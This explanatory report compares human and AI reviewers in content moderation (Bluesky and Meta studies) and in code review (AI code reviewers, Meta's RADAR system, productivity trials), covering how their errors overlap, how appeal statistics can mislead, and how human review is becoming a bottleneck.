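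They suggest using AI as a first filter, with people checking what it flags. This is the rule from the pneumonia example that the AI and the person must both flag a case. Based on the reported scores, Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged about 960 of the 1,500 videos and missed about 16 that it should have flagged. If reviewers watched only the 960 and their errors were independent of the model's, the team would make about 44 errors, compared with 41 for reviewers alone, but would cost 30% less. The saving could be much larger on an ordinary feed, where far fewer videos need flagging.

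### Newer models on Bluesky

Chou and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, on text posts from Bluesky. The models agreed with Bluesky's moderators about whether a post was rude on 84% to 91% of posts. The moderators and two of the researchers agreed with one another on 83% to 92%. On this task, replacing a moderator with a model would cause about as much disagreement as replacing one with another person. But a model and a person who agree with the moderators equally often can still disagree with them on different posts.

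Majumdar and colleagues tested models from 2026 on posts with text and images. The models were given Bluesky's policy and detailed rules for applying it, and the researchers used their own judgements as the reference labels. The table shows the results for the 1,000 random posts, with counts calculated from the reported rates.

| | Precision | Recall | Harmful posts found (of 27) | Harmless posts flagged |
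|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 18 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 16 | 35 |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 18 | 25 |

Gemini 3.5 found six times as many harmful posts as Bluesky's combination of people and software. The numbers are small, though, and not entirely consistent. Bluesky labelled 0.6% of the random posts, which would mean it found about 6 harmful posts rather than 3.

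Such models are cheap per post but expensive for a whole platform. Gemini 3.5 cost up to $49 for 4,000 posts, or about 1.2 cents each. At that price, judging the 60 billion posts Facebook had each month in 2023 would cost over $700 million a month. If Facebook's posts resembled Bluesky's, the model would also flag about 2 billion a month, or 130,000 for each of Facebook's 15,000 reviewers. A large platform therefore needs cheaper software to filter posts first, and has to decide many of the flagged posts without human review.

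The model's confidence is only a rough guide to which posts need human review. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that every language model it tested as a moderator was overconfident. Sending the least confident half of the items to people lowered the error rate on the rest, but much more for some models than for others, and no large platform could review half its posts. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) instead trains a second model to predict when the first is wrong. Much like the ideal routing rule, it accounts for how serious errors are and how much human review costs.

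### Mistakes and differences in threshold

Two moderators can disagree about a comment simply because their thresholds differ, like the two radiologists who recommend follow-up at different probabilities. The platform can resolve such disagreements by stating its policy more clearly, and it gains nothing from working out which moderator should see which comments. The lawn-care video is a different case because it isn't about drugs under any reasonable threshold.

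If a person and an AI differed only in their thresholds for flagging posts, the stricter one would flag every post the other flags, plus others. When each flags posts that the other doesn't, that suggests they also notice or value different things.

Barnoy compared how OpenWeb's AI system, its professional moderators, and 863 registered users judged ten uncivil comments on AOL, a news and email portal. The AI system and the moderators had judged the comments in normal operation, and the users later said whether each should stay up.

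| | Professionals published | Professionals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **AI published** | 4 | 3 |
| **AI held for approval** | 1 | 2 |

The professionals were stricter overall, but they published one comment that the AI had held. Ten comments are too few to show whether this is typical. The AI's decisions to publish were also less final than the professionals', since a moderator was going to check those comments anyway.

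Users voted to keep the comments up in 66% of their decisions, compared with 70% for the AI and 50% for the professionals. They agreed with the AI 65% of the time and with the professionals 54% of the time. About 6 points of this gap come from users and the AI being similarly lenient. If everyone had kept comments up at their actual rates but chosen which ones at random, users would still have agreed with the AI 56% of the time and with the professionals 50%.

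The users' reasons also suggest that some disagreements with professionals come from different thresholds for removal. When users voted to keep a comment, 38% of the time they said it wasn't toxic, and 35% of the time they said it was toxic but not enough to justify removal. In the second group, they may have seen the same problem as a professional who blocked the comment. Professionals also have to consider the publisher's legal and reputational risks, which users don't.

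These results don't show who was right, because the study had no reference label to check the three parties' opinions against. Users saw the comments without the surrounding conversation, and seeing it might have changed their opinions. OpenWeb designed and ran the survey and paid modest research expenses, though Barnoy did the analysis independently.

Instructions can greatly change a model's threshold for flagging posts. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, adding detailed rules to short descriptions of each violation roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and brought it closer to the human share. When Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen3.5 called it safe, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen3.5 tended to cite the exceptions. A second model can therefore disagree with the first without correcting a mistake.

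Thresholds may also explain part of Bluesky's low recall. A platform that removes only the clearest violations will have high precision and low recall, perhaps deliberately. But Bluesky wasn't simply more lenient than the researchers, who judged 16% of the posts in a separate set it had labelled to be harmless. Researchers can reduce the effect of differing thresholds by scoring clear and disputed cases separately, as *The Gray Area* (2026) does with decisions by Reddit moderators.

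### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

In March 2026, Meta announced it would move more of its moderation on Facebook and Instagram to advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside companies. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied reviewers. Meta said it would introduce each system only after that system had consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still make the most critical decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

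By June, language models had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). For some types of content, Meta planned to replace more than 90% by the end of the year, as The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* also reports. The Financial Times's sources expected savings of billions of dollars a year, while Meta said its aim was better quality.

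Meta says that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. If both figures come from the same posts, the AI systems would have to be better than people at telling violations from harmless posts. A different threshold for removing posts couldn't explain both figures, because a stricter system would find more violations but would normally also wrongly remove more harmless posts.

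Even so, the average doesn't show whether the reviewers were catching errors that the AI makes. Suppose both judge the same 10,000 posts, and the reviewers get 1,000 wrong and the AI 870, which is 13% fewer. The errors could overlap in very different ways:

| | Both wrong | Only reviewers wrong | Only AI wrong | Perfect-selection ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI repeats some human errors and adds none | 870 | 130 | 0 | 91.3% |
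| Errors mostly differ | 270 | 730 | 600 | 97.3% |

In the first case, the platform loses nothing by replacing the reviewers, but in the second it introduces 600 errors that they would have avoided. Meta said in its announcement that AI was stopping 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, but it gave no matching figure for violations that only people find.

People can also be better on some groups of posts even when the AI has a lower average error rate. Suppose reviewers are wrong on 10% of posts in every language. The AI is wrong on 7.5% of posts in the languages that make up four fifths of the total, and on 13.5% in the rest. Its overall error rate is 8.7%, again 13% lower than the reviewers', but it makes 35% more mistakes than they do in the remaining languages. Keeping reviewers for those languages would reduce the overall rate to 8.0%, without the platform having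 to predict errors post by post.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees complained to the Guardian in November 2026 that Meta's moderation AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts it shouldn't. They also said that users now found it harder to get such mistakes corrected. Some moderation teams had lost half or two thirds of their staff, according to a passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). Meta rejected claims of political bias and said that users could appeal.

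These accounts don't include error rates, and an employee who deals with complaints sees mainly the failures. The accounts are compatible with Meta's figures, since a system can improve on average while getting worse in some languages. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds a count by the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly rate rose sixfold, but the count doesn't show how many takedowns were mistakes, and people may have become more likely to report takedowns to the group.

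Test results broken down by language would help settle the matter. Soon after the March announcement, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, welcomed the possible gains but urged Meta to publish how its models perform across cultures and conflict zones (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). To show what reviewers still add, Meta would also need to have people and the AI separately judge the same random sample of posts, and publish the joint error table.

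TikTok is making a similar change. In August 2025, it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). The company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection, but the remainder could be as many as 5.6 million videos. The 97% covers only videos that TikTok removed, so it doesn't measure how many harmful videos the software missed.

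### What appeals can't show

The share of appeals that succeed can be a poor measure of how often a platform removes posts wrongly. A second reviewer checks the first decision, but the posts that people appeal are not a random sample. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Users appeal 40 of the wrongful removals and 45 of the other 900. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, it restores 40 of 85 posts, a reversal rate of 47%, although only 10% of its removals were wrong.

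If the platform then makes appealing so tedious that half as many people do it, it will restore only 20 posts, even though it has made just as many mistakes. So if users now struggle to get help, as the employees complain, Meta could have fewer reversals without having become more accurate.

The second reviewer must also be able to notice the first one's mistake. If the same language model decides both the removal and the appeal, it will probably repeat many of its errors, and the platform will record them as confirmed decisions. At Meta, people have usually handled appeals, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026).

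People have no reason to appeal when a platform leaves up their harmful posts. Of the 1,000 random posts, Bluesky didn't remove or label any that the researchers considered harmless, so its appeal record could have looked perfect while it missed most of the harmful ones. User reports can reveal some of these misses, but only if someone reads them. Facebook warned in 2020 that some reports would get no human review, and it still wasn't fully reviewing reports in 2023, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023).

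The same gap can affect the AI. Heise online reports that Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. A model can learn from these decisions which removals were mistakes, but they contain few examples of violations that nobody noticed, which is another example of the selective-labels problem. The models may also learn the reviewers' habits, which would make their errors overlap more with human ones.

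Totals in transparency reports are also easy to misread. Meta's mistaken removals fell by half between the end of 2024 and mid-2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. But Meta had loosened its policies in January 2025, and total removals in some categories also fell by as much as half. If both numbers halve, the share of removals that are mistaken stays the same. Meta also reported that the amount of rule-breaking content had stayed about the same in most areas, but it measured this against its new rules.

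## Coding: who writes a change and who checks it

Radiologists and content moderators judge existing material, but coding involves both writing a change and checking it. A person or an AI agent writes the change, then a person, an AI reviewer or both check it before it is merged into the shared code. If language models do both jobs, the reviewer is more likely to miss the writer's mistakes, because the models' errors overlap.

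Automated tests are a third checker. They run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests can also settle disagreements, which a second opinion on an X-ray can't. A reviewer who suspects a bug can often find an input that triggers it, and anyone can then run the program to confirm it. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, counted 14,446 AI-written fixes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real requests from open-source projects. A stricter set of tests rejected 18.6% of them.

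### What slips past two reviewers

Suppose an AI agent writes 100 changes that pass the tests, and 20 of them contain a defect. Working alone, an AI reviewer would catch 60% of the defects and miss 8, while a human reviewer would catch 50% and miss 10. The number that both miss depends on how many of the same defects they catch.

| How the catches fall | Both catch | Only AI catches | Only human catches | Both miss |
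|---|---|---|---|---|
| As little overlap as possible | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Independent | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Human catches only defects the AI also catches | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

If the AI and human reviewers catch defects independently, 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 4% of the changes get through with a defect. If the human catches only defects that the AI also catches, 8% get through, the same as with the AI reviewer alone, and the human reads 100 changes without finding any extra defects. Even with independent catches, the human reads 25 changes for each extra defect found.

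The difference between 4% and 8% matters more in code than in a set of X-rays, because later changes build on earlier ones and a single defect can stop the whole program. If a release contains 20 changes and defects occur independently, the chance that at least one is defective is 56% at the 4% rate and 81% at the 8% rate. But a team can usually reverse a bad change once it notices the problem.

Two code reviewers can also combine their findings more easily than two radiologists can. When radiologists disagree about a shadow, someone has to guess who is right. A code reviewer who reports a defect says where it is, and whoever wrote the change can check whether it is real. The team can therefore fix nearly every defect that either reviewer finds, as long as it has time to check the false alarms too. If the AI reviewer objects to 15% of the 80 sound changes, it raises 12 false alarms along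 with the 12 defects it catches.

### What people and AI notice in the same changes

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) compares 447 suggestions that human reviewers made on 179 changes to open-source projects with ChatGPT-4 Turbo (2023) reviews of the same files. ChatGPT made the same suggestion in only 45 cases, or 10%. The share rises to 23% when it includes cases where ChatGPT noticed the problem but was vague or proposed a different solution.

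ChatGPT also made 1,189 comments that matched nothing the human reviewers had written. The researchers sampled these and could assess 269. They judged 43% meaningful and 25% wrong or irrelevant, and the rest were generic requests to double-check something. If the sample is typical, ChatGPT made around 500 useful points that the reviewers hadn't, slightly more than the reviewers made.

The match rate was similarly low for every broad type of suggestion. ChatGPT missed every faulty "if" condition that a person had spotted. But it caught a bug that the human reviewers had overlooked, where the code shortened one list of website domains and saved it under another list's name. Showing the model all the files in a change led to even fewer matches, so lack of context doesn't seem to explain the low overlap.

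These figures may exaggerate how much people and AI differ in what they notice in code. A reviewer may notice that an error message could be clearer and decide not to mention it, so a problem left out of a review wasn't always missed. The model is also very old.

A study with newer models found even less overlap, though in an unusual kind of file. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents in plain language how to work on a project. No test can show whether such an instruction is sensible. The two kinds of reviewer concentrated on different problems:

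| Type of concern | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The instruction is trivial | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Inconsistent with another rule or file | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Spelling, formatting or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

People and AI both reviewed 139 changes with AI-written instruction files, and in 109 of them a person raised a concern the AI had missed. Yang and colleagues then ran three coding agents on past changes to see how many of 1,912 human concerns they would find. Codex with GPT-5.5 found 1.3%, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 found 3.2%, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4-pro found 3.9%. Together they found 6.9%. Most of the missed concerns were substantive, since change authors acted on 71% of those with a known outcome.

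This test's list contains only what people noticed, so it can't measure what the agents noticed and people didn't. AI reviewers do much better on ordinary code. Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark in which individual tools found 20% to 32% of the known concerns and another in which the best tool found 73% to 77%.

Developers seem to find AI suggestions less useful than human ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' suggestions, a significantly lower share than for human suggestions. False alarms could explain this, but developers might also find it easier to ignore a machine than a colleague. Over 95% of the AI comments were about defects or code improvements, while people also discussed testing, asked questions and shared project knowledge.

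### False alarms and defects that pass the tests

To count false alarms, researchers need changes that they know to be correct. Shen and colleagues had three of Anthropic's models from 2026 review 90 AI-written fixes to Django, a tool for building websites. All the fixes had passed the original tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed the stricter tests. Here are the results at the highest effort setting they used:

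| Reviewer | Wrong fixes accepted | Correct fixes rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 51% | 11% | $0.01 |

If 16.7% of incoming fixes are wrong, as the stricter tests suggest for Django, then 83.3% of fixes are correct when a project accepts them all. If it accepts only those Opus approves, 91.2% of the accepted fixes are correct. That is a modest improvement, but at 12 cents a review it could still be good value.

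These figures may understate the AI reviewers' ability. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original request may not have required the behaviour the stricter test checks, so accepting them might have been reasonable. Opus also seemed to have memorised many of the official fixes during training. Shen and colleagues found that it accepted 71% of the wrong fixes in reviews that drew on memorised fixes and 46% in the others, though harder fixes might explain some of the difference.

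*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) found almost the opposite. AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of programs with planted bugs, but when they had to explain their decisions, they rejected 14% to 16% of the correct programs. Planted bugs are probably easier to find than mistakes that have survived a set of tests, so an AI reviewer's catch rate depends heavily on which mistakes the tests have already removed.

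Neither of these studies had people review the same code. An older experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), did have people look for planted defects, but it tested whether an automated review would help them. Reviewers who started from one found no more of the defects than those who worked without it. Crupi and colleagues explain that the automated review drew people's attention to the places it mentioned, so they overlooked problems elsewhere. A team that wants people to find problems independently should probably have them review a change before they see the AI's comments.

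None of these studies measures how often people and AI miss the same defects, which the worked example depends on. Measuring it would require people and current AI systems to separately review a set of changes with known defects. The question is largely open even between AI reviewers. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) lists testing whether different models share blind spots as future work. The low match rates suggest that people notice many things AI doesn't, but noticing a confusing name isn't the same as catching a defect that would crash the program. So nobody knows whether the share of defects that slip through is closer to the 4% or the 8%.

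### Choosing which changes need a person

If people can't review every change, a team could send them only the riskier ones. Suppose a risk score divides the 100 changes into a riskier half with 15 defects and a safer half with 5. The AI reviews all of them, the human reviews only the riskier half, and their catches are independent. In the safer half 2 defects go undetected, and in the riskier half 3 do, for a total of 5. If the human reviewed a random half instead, 6 would go undetected. Having the human rush through all 100 in the same time would be better than reviewing the riskier half only if the human still caught more than 37.5% of the defects.

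Meta does something similar on a very large scale. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR, which decides which changes can skip human review. An AI-written change normally has to pass three checks:

- Fixed rules exclude certain code, such as code that falls under financial reporting law, and sources of changes without a good safety record.
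- A statistical model predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident. Depending on the source, only the safest 20% or 50% of changes qualify.
- A language model reads the code. It has to classify every part of the change as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

If a change fails any check, it goes to a person. The rules for human-written changes are stricter, and by default only the safest 5% qualify. Approved AI-written changes also wait a while before they take effect, so a person can still object.

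RADAR has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them at a third of the rate. But RADAR approves only changes that looked safe to begin with, so these comparisons don't show that it reviews as well as a person. Adams and colleagues write that flagging the riskiest 10% of changes, as ranked by their risk score, can catch 60% of those that cause incidents. If so, the riskiest tenth causes incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest before any review, so selecting safer changes could account for much of the difference.

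A fairer test would send a random sample of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the outcomes. The closest thing in the paper is an expert examination of the incidents, described in a footnote, in which "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This presumably means that human review would have prevented none of the incidents, although experts judging in hindsight can be wrong about what a colleague would have noticed.

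The footnote also points to a general weakness of risk scores. They predict which changes will cause trouble, but to route changes well, Meta would also need to predict where a person would catch something the AI misses.

Meta later let the safest 50% of changes qualify, up from the safest 25%. Adams and colleagues saw no loss of safety, but they give only overall totals, not separate rates from before and after the expansion. They also report that changes under RADAR spent 35% less time in review than human-reviewed ones, and that the time to finish a change fell by "over 330%". The second figure can't be literally true, because a length of time can't fall by more than 100%.

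Other companies may be going the same way. According to *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), an unnamed large technology company used to block all changes during busy periods such as the holiday season. The company has moved towards managing the risk of changes so that safe ones don't have to wait.

### Writing faster and writing better

Most randomised trials have measured how quickly developers work with AI, and the results vary widely. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises an early trial of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types, and three later field experiments. In the early trial, productivity on one small programming task rose by 55.8%. In the field experiments, with 4,867 developers, those with AI completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained most. In a Google trial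 with 96 developers, described in *Echoes of AI* (2025), those with AI were 21% faster, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after accounting for skill and familiarity with the task.

The research group METR found the opposite. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, so a company shouldn't rely on its developers' impressions of whether AI saves time.

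METR's trial is now mainly of historical interest. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, whereas agents can now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The slowdown is also weak evidence about developers who are new to a project, since those in the trial knew their code well and so had less to gain from help.

Writing code faster doesn't show that the code is good. A developer who finishes sooner might leave colleagues with more to review, or with code that is harder to change. *Echoes of AI* notes that earlier trials had concentrated on productivity and that none had specifically targeted maintainability.

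The evidence on defects is mostly observational. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of a change labelled as AI-written. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier. After allowing for this, the difference in fixes was 0.3 points and could easily be due to chance. The study had no data on which files each change affected, so some of the fixes may have had nothing to do with the earlier change.

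### What people still do in late 2026

Nobody may want to merge code that works if, for example, it ignores the project's conventions or solves the problem in a way that causes trouble later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainer would merge an AI-written change, using criteria written by experienced open-source maintainers.

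The second version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks and stricter criteria. A solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero, and the others get a weighted score based on the criteria they meet. When FrontierCode 2.0 launched in October, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

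The 49.1% score shows that the best models still fall well short of maintainers' standards on hard tasks, but it isn't the share of changes a maintainer would accept, because solutions can earn partial credit. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, says that models have trouble working out what users want, respecting constraints that nobody wrote down, and anticipating the long-term effects of a change. Tests rarely check these things, so a person who knows the project may be able to help. But the benchmark doesn't measure how often human reviewers would notice such failings.

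As of September 2026, AI made 91.3% of Google DeepMind's code changes, according to company figures cited in a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu. Only 11.9% of changes were fully autonomous, meaning that a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. The other 88% or so needed someone to steer the AI or contribute to the work.

That 88% covers very different amounts of work, from giving three short instructions to rewriting a central part of the program. It also describes the writing stage, so it doesn't show how many changes a person checked afterwards. A developer who has steered an agent through a change isn't an independent reviewer of it, because if their instructions were based on a misunderstanding, they will probably overlook the same misunderstanding in the finished code.

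### Whether human review becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a team writes 40 changes a week and has time to review 50. If AI agents raise the number written to 100, the backlog grows by 50 a week, and writing faster won't get more changes merged. The team then has to hire reviewers, spend less time on each change or let some changes skip human review. Each minute of a reviewer's time becomes more valuable because more changes need review.

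Several companies already seem to be in this position. At Meta, significant lines of code per human-submitted change rose by 106% in a year and changes per developer rose by 51%, which together imply roughly three times as much code per developer. Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of the growth in changes to AI agents, and report that a falling share of changes is reviewed within 24 hours. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google Cloud's Office of the CTO, says the team's bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which the time spent reviewing each change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

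In the instruction files that Yang and colleagues studied, 72% of changes got no substantive review from anyone. A review queue can therefore look short because nobody is reading the code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found signs of declining attention in open-source projects for AI research and development. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. But the number of human comments per thousand lines of code fell for all changes, including those with no trace of AI.

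Better AI reviewers could ease the bottleneck in finding defects, but reviewing each other's changes also teaches colleagues how the program works. They need that knowledge when something breaks or when they have to direct the next agent. Adams and colleagues consider losing some of this learning acceptable at Meta for now, because the changes that skip human review are unlike those people normally review. They expect this could change as RADAR takes on more code changes.
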